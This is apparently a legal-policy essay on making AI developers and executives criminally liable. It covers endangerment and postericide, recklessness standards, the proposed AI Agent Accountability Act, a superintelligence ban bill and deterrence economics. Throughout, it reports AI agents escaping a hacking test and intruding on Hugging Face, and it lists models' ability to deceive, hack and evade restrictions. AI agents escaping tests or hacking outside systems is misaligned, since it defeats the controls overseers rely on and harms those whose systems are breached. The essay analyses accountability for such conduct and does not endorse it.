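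British safety law goes further by making it a crime for employers to expose the public to a risk that they could reasonably have prevented. In 1993 the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of the trustees of London's Science Museum over a cooling system that contained legionella, the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease. The prosecution had to prove only a possibility of danger, not that anyone had breathed in the bacteria.

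An endangerment offence could apply to the manager in the invented case as soon as she started the test, even if the agents never got out and the hospital was unaffected. The engineer had told her there was a one in ten chance that they would get out, and she took that risk whatever the outcome. However, most existing endangerment offences require physical danger to people, and a weak filter often endangers only their data.

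### Postericide

In *Endangering Humanity* (2017), the British political theorist Catriona McKinnon proposed an endangerment offence called postericide, which she defined as "intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity". It would be an international crime, like genocide.

McKinnon's proposed offence would forbid creating or worsening an "extinction mechanism", a process that could quickly kill most or all people if it kept running. McKinnon does not define near extinction by the number of people alive. A few thousand people might be safe if they could reliably have children, while billions would be near extinction if something were about to kill them all. A prosecutor would have to show that the defendant's act was of a type that creates or worsens such a mechanism, but not that anyone had died or that the act could have caused extinction by itself.

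McKinnon bases her case on security rather than the loss of future generations, because she doubts that international criminal law could extend to protecting things like the progress of human knowledge. People living under an extinction mechanism could not count on having food, health or protection from violence, and neither could their children. International criminal law already protects people from this kind of damage.

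She says international crimes currently require intention, and she wants recklessness to count too. She distinguishes attacking people, which means intending to endanger them, from endangering them, which means going ahead despite knowing that the danger is wrong. National laws already punish many people for endangerment, and she thinks international law sometimes should too.

McKinnon's examples show how little a crime that required intent would cover. In one, an American president who believes that climate change is a hoax pulls out of the Paris Agreement, and the world warms by 7°C. In the other, a fossil fuel company cools the planet by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere, then collapses in a financial crash, after which temperatures shoot up. Neither the president nor the company intends to kill anyone. The president may not be reckless either, because he sincerely thinks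 the danger is a hoax and so is not conscious of it. McKinnon says that she is not trying to settle who is at fault in these cases. Requiring offenders to be conscious of the danger would matter a great deal for AI, because some developers think that talk of extinction is nonsense.

She mentions AI only in passing, in a list of technologies that could go horribly wrong, and adds that there is much less evidence and theory about such dangers than about climate change. This makes AI a hard case for her test, which she takes from the philosopher Henry Shue. He argues that people should act on a danger without knowing its exact probability if the possible loss is massive, prevention would not cost too much, and the mechanism is well understood and the conditions for it are building up. The July 2026 intrusion made it much easier to understand how agents get out of a test, but how they would go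 on to kill billions of people is still disputed.

*International Criminal Law and the Future of Humanity* proposes a narrower crime, omnicide, defined as the intentional destruction of humanity. The paper considers this urgent partly because technologies with both peaceful and destructive uses are developing rapidly. The crime would cover a cult that used an AI model to design a plague meant to kill everyone, but not the company that trained the model, unless the company shared that intent.

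McKinnon expects most postericidal conduct to come from states and multinational companies, but international courts try individuals. She left the question of how to link a person to a company's conduct for later work. In The New Institute's interview *What is hope to you?*, she said that certain agents are "vicariously liable" for what such large groups do. Vicarious liability means being liable for what others did, which is difficult to combine with recklessness because recklessness depends on what the defendant personally knew. If a chief executive could be guilty of postericide without having been reckless himself, the offence would work like *Park*, but worldwide and with much heavier penalties.

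Jurisdiction is also an obstacle, because the International Criminal Court can normally try only citizens of its member states or crimes committed on their territory, and neither the United States nor China is a member. McKinnon concedes that a new crime might make international criminal law more fragile, or lead offenders to hide what they are doing. Her definition is probably more useful to a national legislature that wants to write an endangerment offence than to an international prosecutor.

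### The comparison with drunk driving

McKinnon compares postericide to drunk driving, as does the economist Dean Baker in the title of his 2026 article on Sam Altman. The comparison works well in one respect, because a drunk driver who gets home safely has still committed a crime, and few people think the police should wait until he hits someone before intervening.

The comparison with drunk driving works less well as a guide to proof. Drunk driving is easy to prosecute because prosecutors don't have to show how dangerous a particular driver was. As McKinnon explains, legislators can look at how often drivers with different blood alcohol levels kill people, decide how much risk is acceptable, and set a limit. In most American states the limit is 0.08%, and police can test drivers at the roadside.

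There are no figures on how often a given kind of AI model causes extinction, and there never will be. A legislature could instead go by the computing power used in training, as SB 1047 did, but that measures a model's size and is weak evidence of how careful its developers were.

For smaller dangers, a legislature could define workable offences now. It could make it a crime to run a hacking test with the monitoring switched off or, after agents have escaped from a test, to restart it before an independent engineer has checked the new barriers. A prosecutor could prove either offence from the company's records. Developers reported enough escapes in 2026 to give legislators some idea of what to prohibit.

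In comparing Altman to a drunk driver, Baker also assumes that Altman has no good reason to take the risk. A drunk driver could have called a taxi, but AI developers say that their models will cure diseases and that someone worse would take over if they stopped.

### A chief executive who has warned of catastrophe

Suppose a legislature made it a crime to endanger life by reckless AI development, using the Model Penal Code's definition of recklessness. Against a chief executive who has publicly warned that AI might kill everyone, and whose company is training its next model, the argument would run:

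1. Building this model creates a substantial risk of killing a great many people.
2. The risk is unjustifiable.
3. She is aware of it.
4. She disregards it by going ahead.

If all four are true, and her conduct departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave, she is guilty.

Public statements by AI chief executives come close to supplying some of the evidence. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In September 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic estimated a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a year later he published an essay calling on the industry to slow down.

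A risk can be substantial for the purposes of recklessness even if the harm is unlikely. In 1997 Nathan Hall skied too fast down a slope in Colorado, hit another skier and killed him. Two lower courts threw out a charge of reckless manslaughter because a death had been less likely than not. In 2000 the state's Supreme Court reinstated the charge, holding that whether a risk is substantial depends on both the severity and the probability of the harm. The jury convicted Hall only of a lesser crime, criminally negligent homicide. By the court's reasoning, a 1% chance of extinction is easily substantial.

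Tying the risk to a particular model is harder. When a chief executive puts the risk at 25%, she means the risk from AI in general, over many years and many companies. If 50 models share that risk equally, each accounts for about half a percentage point, which is still 40 million expected deaths in a population of eight billion. But the prosecutor would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the risk from this model was substantial, while reputable experts testified that it was close to zero. The chief executive's estimate is good evidence of what she believed, but much weaker evidence of the actual risk.

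The defence would probably first argue that the risk was justifiable because a less careful company would get there first if the defendant stopped. Republican senators made a similar argument about competition between countries at a Senate hearing on September 30, 2026. Joni Ernst of Iowa did not want to "fall behind China", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), and Rick Scott of Florida also stressed the need to compete.

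If this is true, it is a real justification. Suppose her model would carry a 1% chance of catastrophe and the rival's 3%, and only the first to finish matters. If she has an even chance of winning, staying in the race lowers the overall risk from 3% to 2%. But if her presence makes both companies hurry, raising the risk from her model to 3% and from the rival's to 5%, the overall risk is 4%, which is higher than if she had left. Her defence therefore depends on how rivals respond to her, and she is not a neutral judge of that. Every developer can also claim to be more careful than its rivals, and these claims cannot all be true.

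Rivals sometimes agree to slow down too. Lau and colleagues report that in September 2026 OpenAI joined Anthropic in pledging to slow down and paused training of its most capable models. A chief executive who turned down an offer like that would have a much weaker defence. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggested at the hearing that slowing American developers would also slow China's.

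She could also point to the benefits. The law lets a surgeon perform an operation that will probably kill the patient if it is the patient's only chance of survival. But the patient consents to the operation and stands to gain from it, whereas most of the people an AI company puts at risk have not consented.

The benefit to weigh against the risk is only what the world would lose by waiting. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would mean six million more deaths. If the same delay cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, it would save 80 million lives on average, so going ahead would be very hard to justify. If it cut the risk by only a hundredth of a percentage point, it would save 800,000 lives on average, and the developer would be right to go ahead. A jury would have to decide which figure is closer to the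 truth, although nobody can measure it.

The 2021 definition of ecocide, another proposed international crime, is one attempt to deal with this problem. It covers reckless disregard for environmental damage that would be "clearly excessive" compared with the expected social and economic benefits. An AI offence with the same wording would not cover close cases. Most chief executives would probably also not be guilty of recklessness just for building a model, especially while the government encourages them to build it.

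Her warnings help the prosecution most in showing that she was aware of the risk. She might answer that she was talking about the distant future or other companies, or that her own safety measures have dealt with the problem. A former Anthropic researcher has said that the leading companies know AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade", according to the Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face*. Even if he is right about the companies, a prosecutor would need to show what she thought about this model.

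Under a recklessness offence, a developer who thought the danger was science fiction could build the same model as a more worried rival, with fewer precautions, and be innocent because he was not aware of any risk. The main attraction of a negligence offence is that it could avoid this uncomfortable result.

Under the Code, she disregards a known risk if she goes ahead in spite of it. This is true even if she worries about the risk or employs a large safety team, just as a drunk driver can still be convicted if he takes the back roads. Her precautions matter only because they may make the remaining risk smaller and easier to justify.

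The argument is therefore weakest against the decision to build a model, because the second premise then depends on guesses about rivals and the future. It is much stronger against particular decisions about how the model is developed and run. For example, even if competition with China justified training a dangerous model, it would be unlikely to justify running it behind a faulty filter that an engineer could have fixed in two days.

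### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Hawley chaired the September 30 hearing and used it to promote his own bill. He said that AI agents are products, and that if a company makes one "in a reckless kind of way" and it crashes a hospital's emergency room, the people who made it should be responsible. The day before the hearing, AI executives had signed safety commitments at the White House that President Trump called "morally binding". Roll Call reported that Altman declined Hawley's invitation to testify. OpenAI said the invitation had arrived only the previous Friday.

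Ohm, the Georgetown law professor, put more weight on civil law. LaCasse reports that Ohm suggested letting victims of an AI agent's cyberattack sue the agent's developer under the federal hacking law, and imposing strict civil liability when such an attack causes death or serious physical injury.

The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Hawley and Murphy announced at the start of October, would add criminal and civil liability to the hacking law. The bill has separate tests for operators, who run an agent, and developers, who make it. As 葉 describes it, operators are liable if they know that their agent will "recklessly" cause damage or loss by hacking. The wording is odd because software cannot consciously disregard a risk. Hawley said more simply that users would be liable for reckless deployment.

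He also described the developer's test as one of reckless design, but by 葉's account negligence is enough, meaning that the developer lacked reasonable safeguards and knew or should have known that its agent could hack. The second part would be easy to prove against a frontier developer, because a company that tests how well its model can hack can hardly deny knowing that it might. Nearly every case would therefore depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable.

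During an internal test, such as the one that led to the July 2026 intrusion, a company is both developer and operator. A prosecutor could then choose the legal standard for developers, which is easier to meet. The manager in the invented case would face a serious risk of conviction under that standard if she counts as a developer.

Much therefore depends on how the bill defines "developer". If the term covers anyone who develops an agent, it fits the engineer who wrote the code better than the chief executive who set the launch date. If it covers only the company, prosecutors could convict an executive only by showing that she conspired with others or helped them commit the crime, which would bring back most of the difficulty about intent. The safest definition would name the people with authority over the safeguards.

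Murphy clearly expects individuals to be liable. He said that companies and their executives must face punishment when their agents hack, and that executives could go to jail if their products cause harm. In the headline of his press release, he promised to make developers put safety first "or Face Prison Time". The bill amends the hacking law, so its sentences would presumably come from that law unless it sets its own. The current maximum for a first offence of breaking into a computer and recklessly damaging it is five years in prison.

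According to 葉, the US Attorney General and state attorneys general could both bring cases, including for attempts and conspiracies. The states' role could matter a great deal if federal prosecutors remain as reluctant as they have been. But state officials do not normally prosecute federal crimes, so they may be limited to civil suits.

Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote on October 1 that the senators had introduced the bill, but LaCasse wrote a day later that they had announced plans to introduce it. Either way, its prospects looked poor. Republican senators had blocked attempts to fast-track two other AI safety bills in September. According to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the White House continued with its voluntary approach in October and set up a task force to assess AI's risks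 and opportunities within 120 days.

The civil half of the bill may have a better chance than the criminal half. The White House would rather rely on lawsuits than on new rules, but experts doubt that current law covers rogue agents (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Because the administration wants lawsuits to keep AI safe, it has some reason to make sure that victims can win them.

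### Prison for failing to notice

The "should have known" standard is common in civil suits but much more controversial in criminal statutes. The legal philosophers Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan argue that nobody deserves punishment for negligence, because a person who is unaware of a risk has not chosen to take it. H.L.A. Hart, the best-known defender of the opposite view, thought people could be blamed for not paying attention if they had the ability and a fair opportunity to pay attention.

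Hart's conditions fit an AI executive fairly well, since she chose the job, has experts to advise her and can order an investigation. It is less certain that a jury would judge her fairly. After an accident, the one warning that mattered stands out and the hundreds that came to nothing are easy to forget, so jurors might conclude that she should have known about a flaw that no competent person would have picked out at the time.

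American courts sometimes imprison managers for negligence. In 1994, Edward Hanousek was supervising a rock-quarrying project beside a railway in Alaska. Workers had covered part of a nearby oil pipeline to protect it, but they covered no more of it after he took over. While he was at home, a contractor's backhoe struck an exposed section and spilled oil into the Skagway River. Hanousek received six months in prison for negligently polluting the water. In 1999 a federal appeals court upheld his conviction, ruling that it required only ordinary negligence, not gross negligence as defined in the Model Penal Code.

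A court might read the AI Agent Accountability Act the same way. An executive could then go to prison over a lapse that would normally lead only to a claim for damages. Congress could avoid this by requiring gross negligence, or by reserving prison for recklessness and using fines and industry bans for less serious fault.

In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch concluded that the law should not convict AI systems themselves. They preferred more modest changes to the law that applies to people, including new negligence crimes for the improper design, testing and operation of AI.

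Congress could model an AI offence on the Clean Air Act, which punishes knowing conduct more severely than negligence. Negligently releasing a hazardous pollutant and so putting another person in imminent danger of death or serious injury carries up to a year in prison, and doing so knowingly carries up to 15 years. The negligence offence generally exempts employees who were doing their normal work, unless they were senior managers or corporate officers. Under a similar AI law, a chief executive who never asked about a model's safety filter could face up to a year in prison if its failure put someone in such danger, while an engineer who made an honest mistake in building it would generally be exempt.

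## Crimes of building a prohibited AI system

A legislature can make it a crime to build something, regardless of the maker's purpose or precautions. Under US federal law, for example, a hobbyist who knowingly builds a machine gun without a licence commits a felony, even if they lock it in a safe and never fire it. If a law treated some AI models the same way, the manager in the hypothetical case could be guilty even if the agents never got out.

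The main proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced on September 3, 2026 and introduced on September 23. Some people who could face prison under the bill support it. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said of superintelligence that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, thinks the current path will most likely end in an existential catastrophe. The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a similar bill in Britain.

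### What the bill would ban

The definition of superintelligence has two parts, and a system that meets either one is illegal. The sponsors changed both parts between announcing the bill and introducing it, so press accounts differ.

Sanders and Casar's early summary of September 3, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. The introduced text is narrower. It covers only systems that exceed human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). A model that only equalled people in many fields would have met the earlier definition but not this one. Fortune describes a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability", which omits the word "most"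 and so might include systems that outperform people at a single task, such as arithmetic.

The second part covers any system that could work out how to destroy or disempower humanity and then do it. The early summary also mentioned overthrowing or undermining the US government. It would be very hard to test whether a model could disempower humanity, because that depends partly on what the model can connect to and how well people defend themselves. The same model might therefore be legal one year and illegal the next.

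A separate ban on "superintelligence precursor characteristics" would apply much sooner. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that the bill defines these as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence, lists six, and prohibits any system that displays even one. They include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development, and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds a system's capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions.

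The bill would also pause work on "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 1047. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, probably exceeded the bill's threshold. The pause would start immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, so a president who disliked AI could prolong it by leaving posts empty. After the pause, Stan writes, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a model to the public.

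A company that broke the law would face forced dissolution, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". A person would face up to 20 years in prison, though Fortune reports that this maximum would apply only "in some cases". Dissolution could also wipe out a founder's shares, and a dissolved company cannot indemnify its staff, so a defendant might have only insurance to pay for lawyers.

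### Who could go to prison

According to Reason, the bill prohibits anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with a precursor trait, including deploying it only inside the company. A researcher who trains the model develops it, and a contractor who writes part of the training software probably does too. An investor funds it, and a cloud company that stores the finished model might possess it. Criminal liability would therefore extend well beyond executives, unless the bill's criminal penalties apply to fewer people than its prohibition does.

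The mental state requirement is the main protection for people on the edge of a project. The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, so a prosecutor would not have to prove that anyone knew the model was illegal. But recklessness still requires awareness of a risk. A contractor who labelled photographs without knowing what they were for would be safe, as would someone whose pension fund held shares in the developer. A venture capitalist who invested after reading an internal forecast that the next model would run its own research would be at much greater legal risk.

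A recklessness standard also allows some of the arguments that a ban is meant to exclude. If "reckless" has its usual meaning, the prosecutor must show that the risk of producing a forbidden system was unjustifiable. The defendant could then argue, as under the recklessness offences, that competition with China or the prospect of curing cancer justified the risk. Precautions would also matter if they made the forbidden trait less likely to appear. Removing material about hacking from the training data might therefore be a defence, but keeping the model behind a good filter would not.

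The sponsors' summary extends the penalties to people who attempt to violate the ban. In American criminal law, an attempt generally requires an intention to commit the crime and a substantial step towards it. Several companies have announced that they intend to build superintelligence. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, called his next company Safe Superintelligence, and Meta named a division Meta Superintelligence Labs. Companies would presumably change such names and slogans quickly if the bill passed. A founder who raised money to build superintelligence and started training it might be guilty of an attempt even if the model turned out to be mediocre. His engineers would be harder to convict if they only wanted to build a better model and doubted that it would be superintelligent.

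### The comparison with nuclear weapons

In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, the sponsors describe the 20-year maximum as similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, but the penalty under the Atomic Energy Act is heavier. The Act forbids anyone without government authority to knowingly take part in developing, making or possessing an atomic weapon, and since 2004 the sentence has ranged from 25 years to life. A different statute sets a 20-year maximum for helping a foreign terrorist power's nuclear weapons programme.

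The comparison with atomic weapons is weaker on how easily a person can know that he is breaking the law. The Atomic Energy Act defines an atomic weapon by its principal purpose, which must be use as a weapon or the development of one, and the builder knows his own purpose. He also needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which he can't lawfully hold without a licence and is very unlikely to acquire by accident.

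A team that trains a model to write better software may unintentionally make it better at breaking into computers, because both tasks draw on the same understanding of code. This can happen even when the team has a lawful purpose and uses ordinary materials. Yet the AI bill requires only recklessness, while the nuclear law requires knowledge, even though people are more likely to know what they are making in the nuclear case.

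The sponsors were comparing sentences, and if they are right about the danger, the sentence is not excessive. But federal law on biological weapons would be a better model for the offence itself. Laboratories have good reasons to keep dangerous germs, so one offence, which carries up to ten years in prison, covers knowingly possessing a germ or toxin of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies. The government also lists the most dangerous germs and toxins, which laboratories must register to hold, and a biologist can check the list before ordering a sample.

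### Whether current models are already illegal

Whether today's best models meet the first limb depends on which humans they are compared with. A frontier model can already write better software than an average adult, summarise a contract faster, and answer more questions about medicine, law and chemistry. If the average adult is the standard, a jury could reasonably find that such a model beats human performance in most cognitive tasks.

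If the model has to beat the best specialists, the first limb is much harder to meet. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* describes superintelligence as a system that exceeds the best humans across nearly all cognitive domains. Today's models probably fall short of that, though the gap shrinks each month. Someone would still have to decide what counts as a domain. If chess, Go and poker are separate domains, a system that beats the best players at all three is ahead in three domains, but if games are a single domain, it is ahead in only one. A bill that makes prison depend on whether a system is ahead in more than half of all domains therefore needs an agreed list of them.

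The precursor ban is a more immediate problem for developers. Reason points out that when the sponsors introduced the bill, they said today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The ban lists both traits. The sponsors' press release does not have the force of law, and a court might decide that "automate" means doing the whole job without people. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so at least some current models seem to have the hacking trait.

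In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Lawyers could argue about whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research. The trait of deceiving humans is even broader, since it covers a chatbot that bluffs well at poker.

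Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI, and he hopes the technology will lead to medical breakthroughs. Read literally, though, the precursor ban would outlaw the leading models permanently. Even after the pause, a developer with a charter could not run a model that could hack. The early summary has the new department supervise "the removal of dangerous capabilities", which suggests the sponsors expect developers to modify many models rather than destroy them. However, no one knows how to reliably remove a model's hacking ability without also making it worse at programming.

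### An engineer who cannot see the result

Under the US Constitution, a court can strike down a criminal law as void for vagueness if it fails to give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids, or if it lets officials enforce it more or less as they please.

Suppose an engineer starts a three-month training run. Her company's last model wrote good code but needed a person to design its experiments. Nobody at the company knows whether the new model will need one too. In the ninth week, a routine test shows that it can plan and carry out experiments about as well as a junior researcher.

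She might have committed the crime on the first day, if she knew there was a substantial risk of this result and had no good reason to take it. Or she might have committed it in the ninth week, by letting the run continue. If "automate" means replacing the whole research team, she might never have committed it. Stopping the run might not be enough, because the company would still possess the half-trained model. Under the *Model Penal Code*, possession is a criminal act only if the person has known about it long enough to end it, so she would have a little time. But if she deleted the model, a prosecutor might accuse her of destroying evidence.

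The Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Colautti v. Franklin* (1979). Pennsylvania required doctors performing abortions to try to save a fetus if it was viable or if there was "sufficient reason to believe" it might be. Doctors disagreed about what chance of survival made a fetus viable, and they could face criminal charges for an honest mistake. The court struck the requirement down. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), it struck down a clause that lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes involving "a serious potential risk" of injury. Judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and guess how risky it was. A jury asked whether some unlisted characteristic of a model "could lead to" superintelligence would have even less guidance.

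Courts tolerate a good deal of imprecision. A federal law on designer drugs bans substances that are "substantially similar" to listed ones, so a chemist cannot always be sure whether a substance is banned. The Supreme Court rejected a vagueness challenge to the law in *McFadden v. United States* (2015), partly because prosecutors had to prove that the defendant knew what he was dealing with. The AI bill's recklessness requirement would also help it survive a vagueness challenge, though less than a knowledge requirement would. It also distinguishes the bill from the Pennsylvania law, which could punish doctors who were not at fault.

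The listed traits would therefore probably survive a vagueness challenge, at least one from a developer whose own tests showed that its model could hack. The phrase "could lead to" is a much more doubtful basis for prison. The vagueness objection also conflicts somewhat with the complaint that the bill bans today's AI. If today's models plainly have the listed traits, their developers have enough notice. The bill's problem would then be its breadth, which courts usually leave to Congress.

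Congress could better protect the engineer by borrowing the good-faith clause from the early drafts of SB 1047. She would then commit a crime only if she carried on after the ninth week without reporting the result, a choice she can recognise when she makes it.

### Thresholds and licences

A compute threshold would let her check with simple arithmetic, before she began, whether the training was prohibited. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each fragment of text the model reads. A model with 100 billion parameters that reads 15 trillion fragments needs 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or about 9 × 10^24 operations, which is just below the limit for the pause. While the pause lasted, most cases would depend on this number, and prosecutors could prove it from the company's computing bills.

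A fixed limit on training compute is easy to obey, but it is a poor measure of danger, and the level of ability it permits rises over time. If the computing power needed for a given level of ability halves every year, a training run at the limit in 2029 will produce a model as capable as one that took eight times as much computing power in 2026. Developers can also improve a finished model by training it further or letting it work longer on each problem. The limit would eventually allow the systems that the sponsors most want to stop, while still forbidding large but harmless ones.

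Under a licensing system, the crime would be building a large model without permission or breaking the conditions of the permit. The bill's charters would work much like this. A regulator could require a test every two weeks and an immediate halt if the model exceeded a specified score in hacking or research. Both the regulator and the engineer would know in advance what the engineer had to do, even though neither could predict what the training run would produce. Nuclear law also relies heavily on licences. Companies can lawfully hold enriched uranium and run reactors if they have permission, so the nuclear comparison supports the bill's charters better than its ban.

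In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) would keep the AI regulator but thinks a permanent ban imposed by one country goes too far. He is open to a temporary pause, perhaps of several years. Roll Call reports that Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, also wants something "more measured".

Supporters of a ban could reply that no licence condition is good enough if superintelligence cannot be controlled, and that a regulator under commercial pressure would keep raising the limit. The second point is serious. But a ban still requires someone to judge which systems are too dangerous, and it leaves more of that judgement to prosecutors and juries after somebody has built the system.

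Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill", which he thinks might win some Republican support, against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. The current bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once, and Reason criticises the bill for not defining it. A narrow offence could forbid letting an AI system design and train its successor unless a named person approves each stage. An engineer would know whether anyone had given that approval, even if she did not know how capable the successor would be.

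### Tennessee's chatbot felony

Tennessee's SB 1493 applies the same design to much more ordinary software. The version filed in December 2025 would make it a Class A felony to knowingly train an AI system to do plainly harmful things, such as encouraging suicide or murder. It would also cover less clearly harmful behavior, including providing emotional support through open-ended conversation, acting as a companion, and simulating a human being in appearance or voice. Second-degree murder is also a Class A felony in Tennessee, and the minimum sentence for that class is normally 15 years.

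A company could commit the crime without hurting anyone, for example by training a chatbot that consoled a widower every evening, even if the conversations helped him. A business that sells AI companions would at least know that the law applied to it. A frontier developer's position is less certain, because a general-purpose model learns to comfort people from its training text, whether or not the developer intends it. The requirement that staff act "knowingly" might not protect them for long, since after the first such model they would be practically certain that the next would learn this too.

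The bill also raises a free speech problem that the superintelligence ban mostly avoids. Nearly everything the bill would forbid developers to train a chatbot to say is something a friend may lawfully say. In *Garcia*, in May 2025, Judge Conway was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that a chatbot's output is speech. If higher courts decide that it is, Tennessee would have to justify punishing developers for training chatbots to express kindness.

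## Whether personal liability would deter dangerous decisions

Supporters of personal liability want above all to prevent accidents. They expect executives to take more care if their own money or freedom is at stake. The argument has four premises:

1. Fines on companies are too small, or come too late, to change what companies do.
2. The people who make dangerous decisions gain from them personally.
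3. Those people would decide differently if they were personally at risk.
4. Prosecutors and regulators can identify those people and punish them.

### Whether a bigger company fine would do

Financial penalties against companies can be too small. When newspapers reported in July 2019 that the Federal Trade Commission had approved a $5 billion fine against Facebook, about a month's revenue, the company's share price went up. Penalties can also come very late. A jury ordered Exxon to pay $5 billion in punitive damages for the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, but the U.S. Supreme Court did not settle the amount until 2008, at about $500 million.

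One objection to personal liability is that legislatures could raise fines on companies instead. California and New York capped the fine for a first violation at $1 million, but they could have set the cap at $1 billion. Cases against individuals are also slow. British regulators took five years to fine TSB's chief information officer.

But higher fines stop working once they exceed what the company can pay. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, notes that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and that someone might use AI to spread a worse virus. A company that would go bankrupt at $1 trillion has no financial reason to care whether it causes $1 trillion of damage or $16 trillion. Its chief executive can pay even less, so this is an argument for prison or a ban from the industry, not for personal fines.

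Executives with large shareholdings lose money when the company does. A founder who owns 2% of a company loses $200 million if a court fines it $10 billion, so a big enough company fine already punishes him. Personal liability makes more difference to a hired executive who sells her shares soon after a launch or joins a rival before anything goes wrong. Some dangerous decisions also bring no obvious personal gain. For example, the on-call staff at OpenAI who let the tests continue in June 2026 probably earned nothing extra by it.

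It is hard to find someone to punish when the employees who received the warnings are not the ones who had the authority to act. Prosecutors often charge no individuals even when the company admits wrongdoing. Brandon Garrett's *The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat* (2015) examined cases from 2001 to 2014 in which federal prosecutors agreed not to seek a company's conviction in return for reforms and payments. Prosecutors charged individuals in only about a third of those cases. A law that names the responsible person in advance, or requires that person's signature, would make individual charges more likely.

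That leaves the premise that executives respond to personal risk, which is the hardest of the four to test.

### The price of an early release

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker proposed treating potential offenders as people who weigh costs against benefits. In the simplest version of his model, a penalty deters someone if

probability of the penalty × its personal cost > gain from the offence.

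Suppose a chief executive would gain $50 million by releasing a model two months early, before her staff have finished testing it. The early release has a 1% chance of causing serious harm. If it does, she has a 20% chance of being convicted. Her chance of conviction is therefore 0.2%, or one in 500, so to deter her, the punishment would have to seem at least as bad to her as losing $25 billion.

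No court could collect a fine that large from her, and prison might not deter her either. US government agencies value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, based largely on the extra pay workers accept for dangerous jobs. At that rate, a worker would accept a one-in-500 chance of dying for about $26,000. An executive might want a hundred times as much, but that is still only $2.6 million, so if the model is right, even the death penalty would not deter her.

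Now suppose she must sign a safety certificate before the release, and would have to lie to sign it. If the chance of conviction for the false certificate is 10%, the punishment only has to feel as bad as losing $500 million to deter her. Four years in prison and the end of her career might well feel that bad to someone who is already rich.

The required punishment is 50 times smaller because the offence no longer depends on an accident. When the law punishes only harm, 99 out of 100 such releases go unpunished because they cause no harm. Even if courts convicted her every time harm occurred, the punishment would have to be as bad for her as losing $5 billion. But a false certificate is an offence from the day she signs it, so an investigator could discover it after any of the 100 releases.

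Other offences that don't require harm have the same advantage. If the law required certain tests, inspectors caught a third of violations, and courts convicted in half of those cases, a punishment as bad as losing $300 million would be enough to deter them.

Personal liability for a false safety certificate only discourages lying. An executive could tell the truth about the risks and release the model anyway, unless the law also prohibited the release, as SB 1047 would have done if an unreasonable risk remained. Liability would also have little effect on an executive who sincerely believes that her model is safe.

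An offence that requires harm will usually deter better if it excuses people who took care. Suppose that finishing the tests would halve the chance of harm, to 0.5%. Under strict liability, she would still have a one-in-1,000 chance of conviction after a careful release. Waiting would remove only half her legal risk, so the punishment would have to feel like losing $50 billion to make waiting worthwhile. If the offence required negligence, finishing the tests could remove all her legal risk, and a punishment that felt like losing $25 billion would be enough.

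### How executives judge the risk

Nobody at a real company knows these probabilities, and the people in charge may be badly overconfident about them. In *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey asked chief financial officers to forecast stock market returns by giving ranges they were 80% sure would contain the actual return. The ranges contained it only 36% of the time.

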